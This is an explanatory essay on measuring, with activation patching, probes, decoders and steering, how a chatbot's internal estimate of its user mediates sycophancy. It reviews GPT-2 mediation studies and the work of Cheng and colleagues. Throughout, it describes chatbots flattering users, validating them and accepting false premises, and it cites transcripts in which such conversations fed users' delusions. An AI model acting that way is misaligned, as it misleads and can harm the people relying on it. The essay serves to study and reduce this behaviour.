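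Activation patching is also harder to apply to sampled text. Both studies measured the model's scores for the next word, which are the same every time a prompt is run. Sycophancy usually appears over a whole reply, and a chatbot picks each token partly at random, so an experimenter has to generate many replies per condition and compare averages. The replies also soon diverge. By the twentieth token, the run without the cue may be in the middle of a different sentence, and it is then unclear which of its activations should replace which in the other run. Prompts of different lengths can cause the same problem. Vig and colleagues swapped one word for another and kept only professions that GPT-2 reads as a single token, so every activation in one run had a counterpart in the other. If one prompt adds a sentence of pleading, the activations for that sentence have no counterpart in the run without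 it.

### The four runs

Suppose an experimenter scores replies for sycophancy from 0 to 1 and has an activation that represents the user. The numbers here are invented.

| Outcome | Prompt | User-model activation | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(0, M(0)) | without the cue | its own | 0.20 |
| Y(1, M(1)) | with the cue | its own | 0.80 |
| Y(1, M(0)) | with the cue | patched in from the run without the cue | 0.50 |
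| Y(0, M(1)) | without the cue | patched in from the run with the cue | 0.30 |

Resetting the user model while the cue stays in the prompt lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.50, so the NIE is 0.30. Inserting the cued user model into the prompt without the cue raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30, so the PIE is 0.10. The same change in the same activation matters three times as much when the rest of the network has processed the cue. The interaction (INT) is the difference between the two:

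INT = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))] = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

Since the brackets are the NIE and the PIE, rearranging gives

NIE = PIE + INT.

The total effect is the NIE plus the pure direct effect (PDE), which here is 0.50 − 0.20, or 0.30. Substituting for the NIE gives

total effect = PIE + PDE + INT = 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.60.

The user model alone produces 0.10 of the increase, and the rest of the network alone produces 0.30. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both have changed. An experimenter could therefore correctly calculate that the user model mediates half of the cue's effect using the NIE, or a sixth using the PIE.

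The split can be more extreme than this. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* describes a drug that activates a protein and then combines with it to attack a disease, an example that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the PDE and the PIE are both zero even though the drug treats the disease. Its entire effect is interaction, which the NIE counts as indirect.

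Researchers who patch language models call the two procedures noising and denoising. They call the prompt that produces the behaviour of interest "clean" and the comparison prompt "corrupted", so in a study of sycophancy the clean prompt would be the one with the plea for reassurance. Noising means running the clean prompt and patching in an activation from the corrupted one, and denoising is the same procedure with the prompts swapped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that noising measures the NIE and denoising measures the PIE. Noising is now the usual way to rank a model's components, but Vig and colleagues used denoising, so two papers that each report an "indirect effect" may be reporting different quantities, the 0.30 and the 0.10.

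### The route around the mediator

Interactions arise easily in a transformer because of how its layers combine their outputs. If x is the residual stream entering a layer, the attention heads turn it into

z = x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x),

where each h is the output of one head. Patching the first head replaces h₁(x) and leaves everything else in the sum alone. The rest of the sum is that head's bypass: the incoming stream and the outputs of the other eleven heads, all of which carry information about the prompt. Later layers receive only the total and put it through functions that are not linear, so what the head contributes to the final answer can depend on what the bypass contains.

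The incoming stream x feeds the head and also bypasses it. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) shows why a variable in that position is a problem. In the paper's example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia directly lowers a patient's chance of survival, and it also leads to treatment with antibiotics, which affect survival too. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. They would have to use the value pneumonia takes with AZT for its direct effect on survival, but the value it takes without AZT for its effect on the prescription. The paper calls such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it has to take one value on one path and a different value on the other.

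No experiment on patients can recover an effect of this kind. Two populations could both have pneumonia in a third of patients without AZT and in two thirds with it. In one, the drug causes pneumonia in a third of patients and makes no difference to the others. In the other, it causes pneumonia in two thirds and prevents it in the remaining third. Every possible trial would give the same results in both populations, because each patient either takes the drug or does not. The effect of AZT with the antibiotics held back can still differ between them, since it depends on whether the same patient would get pneumonia both with and without the drug. Avin and colleagues built their proof on a similar pair of models.

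In a transformer, x is the recanting witness because it feeds both the head and the path around it. Isolating the effect through one head requires x to have its cued value where it enters the head and its uncued value on the path around it. This is impossible with patients, but an experimenter can record both runs of a network and combine them. Denoising takes the head's output from the cued run and the bypass from the uncued run, so it measures the PIE, which is the effect through the head with the bypass held at its uncued state. Noising leaves the bypass in its cued state, so its result also includes the interaction between the two paths.

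The same arithmetic applies when the mediator is a direction instead of a head. The bypass is then the part of the activation orthogonal to that direction, plus the activations at all other tokens. Overwriting the whole residual stream at some layer, at every token, would remove the bypass and make the NIE and the PIE both equal the total effect. But that would be true of any cue and any behaviour, so we would learn nothing about the user model from it.

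### Distance and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also worked out what limits the size of the interaction. Write δ_M for the change that the cue causes in the mediator's output and δ_B for the change it causes in the bypass. Let Ψ be the function that turns the residual stream z into the outcome. The four runs correspond to the corners of a parallelogram: the uncued stream, that stream plus δ_M, that stream plus δ_B, and that stream plus both. The interaction is then

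INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max‖∇²Ψ‖,

with the maximum taken over the same region. The first two factors are distances, and the last measures how sharply Ψ curves.

A one-dimensional case shows where this comes from. Let Ψ(z) = z², and let the mediator add m to z and the bypass add b. Then

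INT = (z + m + b)² − (z + m)² − (z + b)² + z² = 2mb.

Here m and b are the distances and 2 is the second derivative of Ψ. If either distance is zero, there is no interaction. If Ψ were a straight line, its second derivative would be zero and there would be no interaction at any distance.

Ψ includes the outcome's measurement scale, which can create an interaction. Suppose a chatbot flatters in 5% of its replies without a cue, and the user model and the bypass each independently multiply the odds of flattery by six. Either alone raises the rate to 24%, and together they raise it to about 65%. In percentage points, the PIE is 19, the NIE is about 41 and the interaction is about 22, but in log-odds the interaction is zero. A large interaction in percentage points is therefore weak evidence that two parts of a network combine in any special way, especially when the uncued rate is close to zero.

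In experiments on six attention heads in GPT-2, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the researchers moved each head's activation, as the formula predicts. They also examined 129 small transformers that a program called Tracr had compiled from hand-written code. Researchers use these transformers to test methods for finding a model's mechanisms. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every input, so good results on such models are little evidence that a method works when the interaction is not negligible.

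### When the two measures disagree

To see how much this matters in trained models, the same researchers computed the average NIE and PIE of every attention head on several tasks. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. In the indirect-object task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to" with the name that appeared only once. In the greater-than task, it has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2:

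| Task | Difference between the two prompts | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | the two names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a word that signals gender | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | the last two digits of the first year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, new names | every name, with none repeated | 0.509 |

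The two measures agreed even less in larger versions of GPT-2. The correlation fell to 0.15 for the indirect-object task with new names in GPT-2 medium, and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. In those cases, a head's importance by one measure barely predicts its importance by the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the similarity of the prompts. They also use this to explain the near-equality that Vig and colleagues found for attention heads, since changing "she" to "he" barely alters the sentence. But textual similarity is only a rough guide, since the greater-than prompts differ by two digits and still gave a correlation near 0.5. The formula depends on how far the activations move and on the curvature of the later layers, neither of which can be determined from the text. Rank correlations also give changes in order among heads with almost no effect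 as much weight as changes among the top heads, so a low correlation can exaggerate the practical disagreement.

Cues for social sycophancy are likely to be at the unfavourable end of this range. A few sentences of distress and pleading change the prompt's tone, length and vocabulary, and often its subject matter. They may move both the user model and the bypass a long way, and the upper bound on the interaction depends on the product of the two distances. If a longer plea doubles both, the bound becomes four times as high. The interaction could still be small, but an experimenter who used such a cue and made only one kind of patch could not tell. Changing "I just want the facts" to "I just want some comfort" would disturb far less of the network, and most of the tokens in the two prompts would still line up.

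### Heads that single patches miss

The indirect-object task is useful for seeing what goes wrong because in 2023 Wang and colleagues mapped the attention heads involved by disabling whole groups of them. They identified 26 heads, including name movers, which copy the correct name to the output, and heads that detect when a name has occurred twice. They also found backup name movers, which become important when the main ones stop working.

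Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's effect on the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. One name mover had a PIE of 2.58, the highest of all 144 heads, but its interaction was −2.28, so its NIE was only 0.29, which ranked twelfth. Inserting its output into a run on the corrupted prompt greatly increased the score difference, but removing it from a normal run reduced the difference only slightly. The four backup heads that behave like name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE.

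Ranking by PIE has the opposite fault. Nine of the heads that help detect the repeated name were in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them was in the top 26 by PIE. The strongest of the nine had an NIE of 1.08 and a PIE of 0.02. The corrupted prompts contain no repeated name, so one head's output had no related signals to combine with. Similarly, a representation of the user such as "wants validation" might change the reply only when the message also contains a decision to validate. Its PIE would then be near zero even if its NIE were large.

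Because of results like these, the researchers recommend reporting the interaction rather than trying to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argued in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that an interaction statisticians often treat as a nuisance can hold useful clinical information.

A single head's interaction still does not show which other heads it depends on. To find that out, the experimenter has to patch components together. For two components A and B,

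effect of patching both = NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where xINT is the interaction between them. The greater-than task has a clear example involving MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Disabling one early MLP lowered the model's score by 0.374, and disabling another lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. Each partly compensated for the loss of the other, so testing them one at a time understated their importance.

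Several backup heads in the indirect-object task follow this pattern. Disabling the three name movers raised one head's NIE from 0.05 to 0.31, and another head went from harming performance by 0.36 to improving it by 0.24. But the effects of three of the four backup heads that behave like name movers changed by 0.02 or less. These three were not standing in for the name movers, even though their negative interactions had suggested that they were.

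The effect of a large group of heads can depend on which other heads are working. Disabling the 26 mapped heads lowered the score by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the score by 1.44 when the mapped heads were working and lowered it by 1.08 when the mapped heads were disabled.

If several parts of a model represent what its user wants, resetting one of them could leave the model's flattery almost unchanged because the others compensate. A small NIE for one direction or head would then be weak evidence against the reassurance explanation. Testing every combination is infeasible because each additional component doubles the number of combinations. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads because they already had a hypothesis about which heads did the same job.

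## Age, gender and education: a mediation test of the user model

In the GPT-2 experiments, researchers could patch a head or neuron without knowing what its numbers represented. The reassurance explanation, however, requires a mediator that represents the model's estimate of something about its user. The closest precedents concern demographic traits, because experimenters can generate conversations with simulated users whose age or gender they have chosen.

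### The dashboard and the Rolls-Royce

The 2024 dashboard study discussed earlier used a system called TalkTuner to show people what a chatbot had inferred about them. TalkTuner displayed the probes' readings beside the conversation and let users change them. According to the project page, *Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the probes were right about 19 participants' age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns, well below their accuracy on simulated users. When the researchers steered the chatbot further towards "upper class", it recommended more expensive cars and New York apartments.

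Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), who co-wrote the study, discussed mediation that October in a lecture, *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*. They showed two routes from the user's message to the answer, one through a user model and the other through "simple word associations". A probe classifies someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy, but it might be reacting only to the brand name.

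To find out, they put car brands from Kia to Rolls-Royce into two sentences, "I have a … car" and "George told me his friend has a … car". A probe that detects expensive brands should give higher readings for the Rolls-Royce in both sentences, while a probe that tracks the user's wealth should do so mainly in the first. They took the comparison to confirm the link from the message to the user model, and the Hawaii example to confirm the link from the user model to the answer.

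These tests don't measure the effect of word associations. The word "Rolls-Royce" could make a chatbot more likely to recommend an expensive hotel, regardless of what it has inferred about the user.

### Two links, measured separately

In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues extended the work to several open-weight chatbots. They used a method they called causal mediation analysis to measure two effects.

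The first is the effect of the user's attributes on the model's activations. Since labelled conversations with real users are scarce, the researchers had ChatGPT and LLaMa play users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses. Linear probes could predict these attributes from the residual stream. Without further training, the probes also predicted the self-reported gender of real Reddit users from their comments with 89.5% accuracy. The researchers then deleted individual words from messages to see how each one affected the probes' predictions.

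The second is the effect of the activations on the answer. To test it, the researchers steered the chatbots along the probes' directions for 120 requests and compared the answers. They report that the user model affected answers in every chatbot they tested, and that steering it had the same effects as stating the user's attributes in the prompt.

These results support the decoding and control claims, but they don't measure an indirect effect. A probe's accuracy measures how reliably it can separate two groups of users, not how far apart the model's activations for those groups are, so it doesn't show whether the steering matched the shift that a real conversation causes. Even if the steering did match that shift, multiplying the two average effects could give the wrong indirect effect, as it could in the immigration experiment.

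Comparing steering with stating the attribute in the prompt comes closer to testing mediation. If steering moves the representation as far as the statement does, the steered answer is Y(0, M(1)) and the answer after the statement is Y(1, M(1)). If the two match, the pure indirect effect (PIE) equals the total effect. This comparison doesn't measure Y(1, M(0)), the answer when the prompt reveals the attribute but the representation has its neutral value.

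For example, suppose a chatbot recommends cars costing $30,000 on average, but $60,000 if the user mentions owning a Rolls-Royce. Steering the model towards "wealthy" without mentioning the car also raises the average to $60,000, so the PIE is the full $30,000. But the brand name alone may bring up luxury cars by association. If resetting the representation while keeping the Rolls-Royce in the prompt lowers the average only to $55,000, the natural indirect effect (NIE) is just $5,000. The wealth representation and the brand association can each produce most of the effect without the other, much as backup heads can replace a disabled head.

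In the abstract, Chen and colleagues cautiously write that the mediation analysis "suggests" a causal role for the user model. They call the analysis "delicate" because of confounding. They originally included non-binary users but had to drop the category because the generated conversations and the resulting probes conflated non-binary gender with sexual orientation. Similar associations could affect the remaining categories and be harder to notice.

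The wording of a request is another source of confounding. *What gives you away* tested how small edits to a message change a probe's prediction about the user. Adding a luxury term such as "five-star" changed the predicted socioeconomic status in 6 of 10 pairs of messages, while adding a budget term such as "cheapest" changed it in only 1 of 16. A request for a five-star hotel is some evidence of wealth, but it also states what kind of hotel to recommend, so it would change the recommendation even in a network with no user model.

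*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) reports that models also form linear representations of users from less direct cues, such as names and occupations. But *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that cues for the same group change a model's behaviour in different ways, with dialect differing most from the others. Some cues may change the model's estimate of the user more than others, or they may affect the answer in ways that don't depend on that estimate. An experiment with only one cue can't distinguish these possibilities.

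### Training a decoder on what the model acts on

A model can be wrong about its user, and the mistaken belief would then affect its answer. Probes trained on users' true attributes may miss this belief. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a report from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a decoder to predict the model's "revealed belief", meaning what its answers imply about the user. For example, if a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

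The researchers wrote prompts about 80 user attributes, such as how often the user exercises. In each, a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) revealed the attribute, and the user then asked a question it was relevant to, such as how many calories to eat each day. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini judged which assumption about the user each reply reflected, and the researchers kept only the examples where that assumption matched the intended attribute. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 109,514 for the 70B version.

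The decoder starts as a copy of the model under study. The researchers insert activations from the original model in place of a row of question marks in the decoder's input, then ask a question such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" They train the decoder to answer with the revealed belief. The activations come only from the user's question, so the decoder cannot read the attribute directly from the system prompt. To test whether the decoder has learned more than a fixed list of attributes, the researchers hold six attributes, including gender and age group, out of the main training set.

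On real conversations from the PRISM dataset, the 8B model's decoder identified users' gender with 61% accuracy, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true genders did. With the 70B model, the decoder scored 47%, while asking scored 26% for free-form answers and 6% for multiple choice. But 47% is no better than guessing between male and female, so the gap mostly reflects how poorly asking worked. Choi and colleagues suggest that stating a user's gender is controversial for a chatbot. Asking the 8B model often worked well for other attributes.

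A follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), made the decoder's evidence easier to inspect by compressing each activation into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768 and making the decoder answer from those alone. With enough training, it matched the earlier decoder on gender and age, which the researchers had again held out. In one example, a system prompt identified the user as a woman, and she asked about brain fog. The relevant concepts included one for words such as "her", "girl" and "she". For a male user asking about hormones, they included the names Jeff and Luis. Neither user's message contained any of these words. The network may therefore represent a user's gender partly with the same concepts it uses for gendered words and names, so resetting those concepts could change more than its estimate of the user.

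### Predicting the effects of causal edits

Choi and colleagues used the decoder to change the model's behaviour. They adjusted the activations in 20 small steps to make the decoder give a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland, then let the model continue from them. When the decoder read every layer, the model's answers usually changed too. A decoder that read only layer 15 was about as accurate, but adjusting activations to change its answer affected the model much less. As in the dashboard study, accurate decoding did not guarantee control over the model's behaviour.

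They also edited the model without using the decoder. They traced which neurons contributed to the model naming a country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. In one prompt, the user describes starting each day with kimchi stew and asks for a Wikipedia-style biography box, which the model must complete with the user's country. Turning up the France neurons made "France" more likely, and the decoder's reading followed the model's behaviour reasonably closely, even though the decoder had not been trained on edits of this kind.

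This is better evidence than accuracy on ordinary conversations, since the readings predicted behaviour in situations that were new to the decoder. It still doesn't establish mediation, because the France neurons could affect the decoded representation and the answer separately. The two would then change together even if the representation had no effect on the answer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests of reading and control does not show that they have found the model's "true" representation, and add that such a representation may not be well defined.

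Their selection of examples also limits what the results can show about mediation. They removed cases where the reply did not reflect the attribute, which would include cases where the model had inferred the attribute but not used it. Keeping these could lower the average indirect effect. The outcome in the France experiment is also unusually close to the mediator, because the model states its belief outright when it fills in the user's country. When a model flatters a user, it does not state what it has inferred about them, and the flattery can have other causes.

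### Is the user model stored or looked up?

A network could form an estimate of the user while processing the first message and reuse it later, or it could compute the relevant information from the user's words each time. Patching has to target different activations in the two cases.

*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (Kamdar, 2025) tested this with beliefs about facts rather than demographic traits. The experiment used a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and 121 statements that people often get wrong, such as that the Great Wall is visible from space. GPT-5-mini played users who believed a statement, disbelieved it or were unsure. After three to six turns on other topics, the user returned with a neutral question. A probe at the last token of that question identified the user's earlier belief 81.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a classifier that used only word frequencies.

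Kamdar then blocked attention from that last token to the part of the first message that implied the belief. The probe's accuracy fell to between 38% and 40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A second probe, for whether the statement was true, stayed above 80%. Kamdar had retrained the probes with attention blocked, so the drop was not just a result of reusing a probe trained without the block. The result fits a mechanism that Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call a lookback, in which the network uses attention to retrieve earlier information when it is needed. They studied characters in stories.

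The experiment shows that the last token depended on access to the first message, but not which information it used from there. The network may have estimated the user's belief while processing that message and stored the estimate in the activations at the message's tokens. Blocking attention to those tokens hides both the estimate and the words. An experimenter could separate the two by leaving only the end of the message visible, where an estimate could draw on everything before it. Kamdar also cautions that the result does not rule out a persistent state, since it concerns only what a linear probe can easily read.

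It also does not show that the decoded belief affects the answer. Steering along the belief direction had no reliable effect, and the directions for different facts were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.2. Patching produced garbled text, which Kamdar attributes to an unresolved bug, so its failure is not evidence against a causal role.

The Transluce decoder could recover an attribute from the user's question even though only the system prompt had revealed it, so the network must have copied some information about the user to later tokens. This is compatible with Kamdar's result because a question about calories makes the user's exercise habits relevant immediately, whereas a belief about the Great Wall isn't relevant to several turns about other topics, so the network is less likely to copy it forward.

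If the network stores its estimate at one token and later tokens read it from there, an experimenter can reset it once, before the reply begins. But if each token of the reply retrieves the cued estimate again from the user's message, resetting only the last token of the prompt may change the first word of the reply and little else, in which case the experiment would understate the NIE. The experimenter would then have to reset the estimate throughout the message. That is harder to do cleanly because the same tokens contain the facts of the user's story, so blocking attention to them would remove the question along with the user model.

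### From demographic traits to intent

*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, takes a similar approach to intent. It divides a model's representation of its user into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief, and finds that these occupy subspaces of several dimensions instead of one general user direction. An activation's position within these subspaces predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and intervening there changes the user profile that the model infers. If the desire for reassurance also spans several dimensions, resetting a single direction could leave much of the model's estimate of that desire in place.

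The Rolls-Royce control can be adapted well to intent. A probe for reassurance-seeking should respond much more to "I just need to hear that it's fine" than to "My sister just needed to hear that it was fine", although both contain nearly the same words. The gap between reading and control will probably appear for intent too, since it appeared with both probes and decoders.

The demographic results are a poorer guide to how large the indirect effect of intent would be. A user who says they want comfort is making a request, unlike one who mentions their age. A chatbot could follow that request directly, just as it could recommend a five-star hotel on request without estimating the user's wealth. Intent also changes more quickly than age or gender. The same person may want comfort in one message and a frank opinion in the next, so an estimate stored at the start of the conversation would soon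 be out of date.

Intent is also harder to label. A survey can establish a user's age, but people may want reassurance and information at once, or not know which they want. Using the model's revealed belief avoids the need for a true label. But in a study of sycophancy, the clearest sign that a model thinks its user wants reassurance is a reassuring reply, which is the outcome the belief is supposed to explain. A decoder trained on such replies could learn to predict flattery without representing the user's intent.

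## Validation-seeking: a test of inferred intent

Experimenters cannot infer a model's assumption from a reassuring reply and then use that assumption to explain the reply, so they need another way to find out what the model assumes. Cheng and colleagues had language models state their assumptions about a user before replying, trained probes to predict those statements from activations, and steered along the probes' directions to see whether sycophancy changed.

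### Asking a model what it assumes

Their method, Verbalized Assumptions, has two forms. In the open-ended form, a model lists its three most likely "mental models" of the user, gives each a probability and then writes its reply. In one example, a user felt left out because a friend had not invited them to her wedding. Llama-3.3-70B gave a probability of 0.5 to a hurt user seeking validation, 0.3 to a confused user seeking an explanation and 0.2 to an angry user seeking empathy.

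In the structured form, the model scores the user from 0 to 1 on nine fixed dimensions, again before replying. Five come from a psychological taxonomy of the kinds of support people seek. The researchers added four that they expected to matter for sycophancy, and predicted the effect of all nine.

| Dimension | A high score means that the user | Predicted effect on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | wants sympathy or care | raises it |
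| Social companionship | wants pleasant company | raises it |
| Belonging | wants connection to a group | raises it |
| Information and guidance | wants knowledge or advice | lowers it |
| Tangible support | wants practical help | lowers it |
| Validation-seeking | wants validation | raises it |
| User rightness | is right | raises it |
| User information advantage | knows more about the situation than the model | raises it |
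| Objectivity-seeking | wants an objective view | lowers it |

The prompts came from six datasets. Three concern social sycophancy: 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, and 800 messages about conflicts between people. A fourth has 7,283 trivia prompts, many of which include the user's right or wrong guess. The fifth, Cancer-Myth, contains questions based on a false belief about cancer, and the sixth, WildChat, is a sample of ordinary chatbot use for comparison.

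In the three social datasets, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended assumptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. For the Reddit posts, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's responses and 27% of those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On trivia questions, the models often wrote "seeking confirmation" instead, and on WildChat, they mostly described people doing creative writing.

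These assumptions partly match human judgments. Three people scored 90 of the prompts on the same nine dimensions, and the researchers measured agreement with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a prompt that people rated high than to one they rated low. Guessing gives 0.5, and the three best models reached about 0.72.

The models' assumptions can also be slow to change. In simulated ten-turn conversations, users stated at every turn what they were seeking, and some switched halfway from validation to objectivity. At the end, the models still scored these users 0.39 higher on validation-seeking than users who had wanted objectivity throughout. A switch the other way left a gap of 0.20, and switches in whether users wanted emotional support left no gap. The lag could come from a stored estimate that updates slowly, or from the models inferring intent afresh from the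 whole conversation, which still contains the earlier requests for validation.

Cheng and colleagues also had models score eight long transcripts from six people who had suffered serious psychological harm during delusional conversations with chatbots. GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores for the assumptions expected to raise sycophancy increased as the conversations went on. Llama-70B's scores decreased, possibly because it handles long texts less well.

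### Rating the replies

To measure sycophancy, the researchers extended the benchmark from the 2025 study of social sycophancy. A language model rates each reply from 1 to 5 on three scales. Validation is how much the reply affirms the user's emotions. Indirectness is how much it relies on suggestions such as "you might want to try" instead of saying what to do. Framing is how much it accepts the premise of the question. The ratings correlated with human annotators' judgements, with an AUC of at least 0.79 on each scale.

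The validation scale measures how warm a reply is, not whether the warmth is excessive. A reply to someone in mourning could deserve a 5 and still be appropriate. Framing is closer to what people usually mean by flattery, because a model that accepts a bad premise fails to tell the user something they need to hear.

The models' stated assumptions predicted these ratings. On average, the emotional support score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with validation, and the user rightness score had a rank correlation of 0.47 with framing. But the models wrote down their assumptions first and could draw on them when replying. Asking for assumptions made some replies more sycophantic. Part of the correlation may therefore come from models staying consistent with what they had just written, which cannot happen in an ordinary chat where nobody asks for assumptions.

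### Finding the assumptions in the activations

The probes avoid this problem, because they read the prompt's activations before the model has written anything. Each one averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the prompt, giving h̄, and predicts a score:

ŷ = vᵀh̄ + b.

The vector v is the direction along which the predicted score rises fastest, and b is a constant. Cheng and colleagues trained 63 probes. They trained 27 on Llama-70B's activations and 27 on those of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, in both cases using scores on the nine dimensions from GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B. The other nine probes used Llama-8B's activations and its own scores.

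On average, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in scores (R²) for the 70B model and 50% for the 8B model. They predicted emotional support best, at 91% and 77%, and user rightness and objectivity-seeking worst.

Some of that fit could come from the probes telling the datasets apart. A probe that distinguishes Reddit confessions from requests for short stories will predict emotional-support scores quite well without detecting anything subtler. The researchers therefore tested the probes within each dataset, measuring how well they separated scores above 0.7 from scores below 0.3. The average AUC was 0.81 to 0.85 for the 70B model, depending on which model had supplied the scores, and 0.72 to 0.81 for the 8B model. Probes trained only on the advice requests did slightly worse on the other datasets. These results are reassuring, but the test leaves out prompts with scores between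 0.3 and 0.7, where the user's aim is least clear and a wrong assumption seems most likely.

It is less clear whose assumptions the probes detect. A probe trained on Gemini's scores finds whatever in Llama's activations predicts those scores. Llama must represent enough of the message for that to work, but it need not make the same assumptions about the user, or any. Scores from Llama-70B gave the best probes for Llama-70B, but also for Llama-8B, whose own scores were too poor to be useful. This seems more likely to reflect the quality of Llama-70B's scores than any special access a model has to its own assumptions. Transluce's decoder, by contrast, learned from what the model's own answers implied about the user.

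To test whether the probes respond to the assumptions themselves, Cheng and colleagues added a sentence to each of 300 prompts. One version read "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" and the other "Assume the user is not seeking emotional support", with similar pairs for the other dimensions. The readings differed in the expected direction for all but two of the probes.

The two sentences share nearly all their words, so a probe that reacted only to "emotional support" would have given similar readings for both. In that respect the test resembles the Rolls-Royce comparison. But users rarely write sentences like these, which state the assumption and tell the model to adopt it. The probes also average over the added sentence along with the rest of the prompt, so the reading could change even if the model represented the user's own message the same way. The test shows that text about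 the user's aims can change the readings, but not how much an ordinary plea for reassurance would change them.

### Steering towards and away from an assumption

The researchers then steered the models along each probe's vector during generation (h′ = h + αv). They tried nine values of α from −4 to 4, where 0 leaves the model unchanged and negative values weaken the assumption. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites a study in which probes could read sycophancy from the residual stream, but steering along the probes' directions did not work. Successful steering here therefore provides evidence beyond the probes' accuracy.

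Most of the predictions held for validation. Steering towards the assumptions expected to raise sycophancy made replies more validating for all but three of the relevant probes, with rank correlations between α and the rating above 0.89. Steering towards information-seeking or tangible support made replies less validating with every probe. Steering towards the first group of assumptions also made replies more indirect, while steering towards the second had no clear effect on indirectness and reduced framing only slightly.

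A rank correlation measures how consistently the rating rises with α, not how far. A rating that rose steadily from 3.00 to 3.08 would have a correlation of 1. For framing, the correlations were below −0.89 for all but one probe, even though the rating changed little.

A change of tone could also have produced the validation results, since the model was steered while it was writing and the validation scale is sensitive to warm wording. Effects on framing would be harder to explain this way, because challenging a premise takes more than a cooler tone, but those effects were small.

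Contrary to the prediction, steering a model towards the assumption that its user wants objectivity made its replies more indirect, with correlations above 0.89 for all but one probe. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. This is plausible, since a model might give a cautious, balanced answer to someone it takes to be seeking an impartial view. It is equally possible that the steering direction represents a detached style of writing. The researchers dropped objectivity-seeking from the group of assumptions expected to lower sycophancy before analysing the group as a whole, so the group results cover only the other two assumptions and do not test the original prediction about all three.

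Steering had much less effect on factual sycophancy. Strengthening the assumption that the user knows more than the model lowered Llama-70B's accuracy on trivia, and steering towards objectivity-seeking was associated with more factual sycophancy overall. On Cancer-Myth, only these two dimensions had a detectable effect, and it was small. Cheng and colleagues note that changing a model's assumptions about the user cannot give it medical knowledge it lacks, and that marking the trivia answers by matching text patterns introduces errors. Alternatively, a user's desire for reassurance may have little to do with why models repeat the user's factual mistakes, which would fit the view that factual sycophancy comes from giving too much weight to information in the prompt.

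### Does cleaner steering imply mediation?

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on the sycophancy ratings and steered along the resulting directions. This reduced sycophancy about as much as steering along the assumption directions did, but it lowered the quality of the replies far more. They measured quality with ArmoRM, a model trained to score replies as people would. Steering along sycophancy directions lowered the score by up to 0.03, more than half, compared with at most 0.008, or about 10%, for assumption directions. They infer from this that assumptions are "a mediating factor" for sycophancy.

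The comparison is useful to a developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot, whatever the mechanism. But it is weak evidence of mediation, because steering could reduce flattery and leave the rest of the reply intact even if the chatbot's estimate of the user never changes when the user asks for comfort.

A direction can still be a mediator even if steering with it has large side effects. If a network first estimates that the user wants validation and then produces a flattering reply, both steps are on the causal path from the cue to the answer. The second step may be harder to change without harming the reply because it is more closely tied to generating the text. The side effects could also depend on the vector's length, since the steering equation multiplies α by the whole vector, and a longer vector changes the activations more at the same α. Comparing the two methods at equal reductions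 in sycophancy would remove this problem, but would still compare only their side effects.

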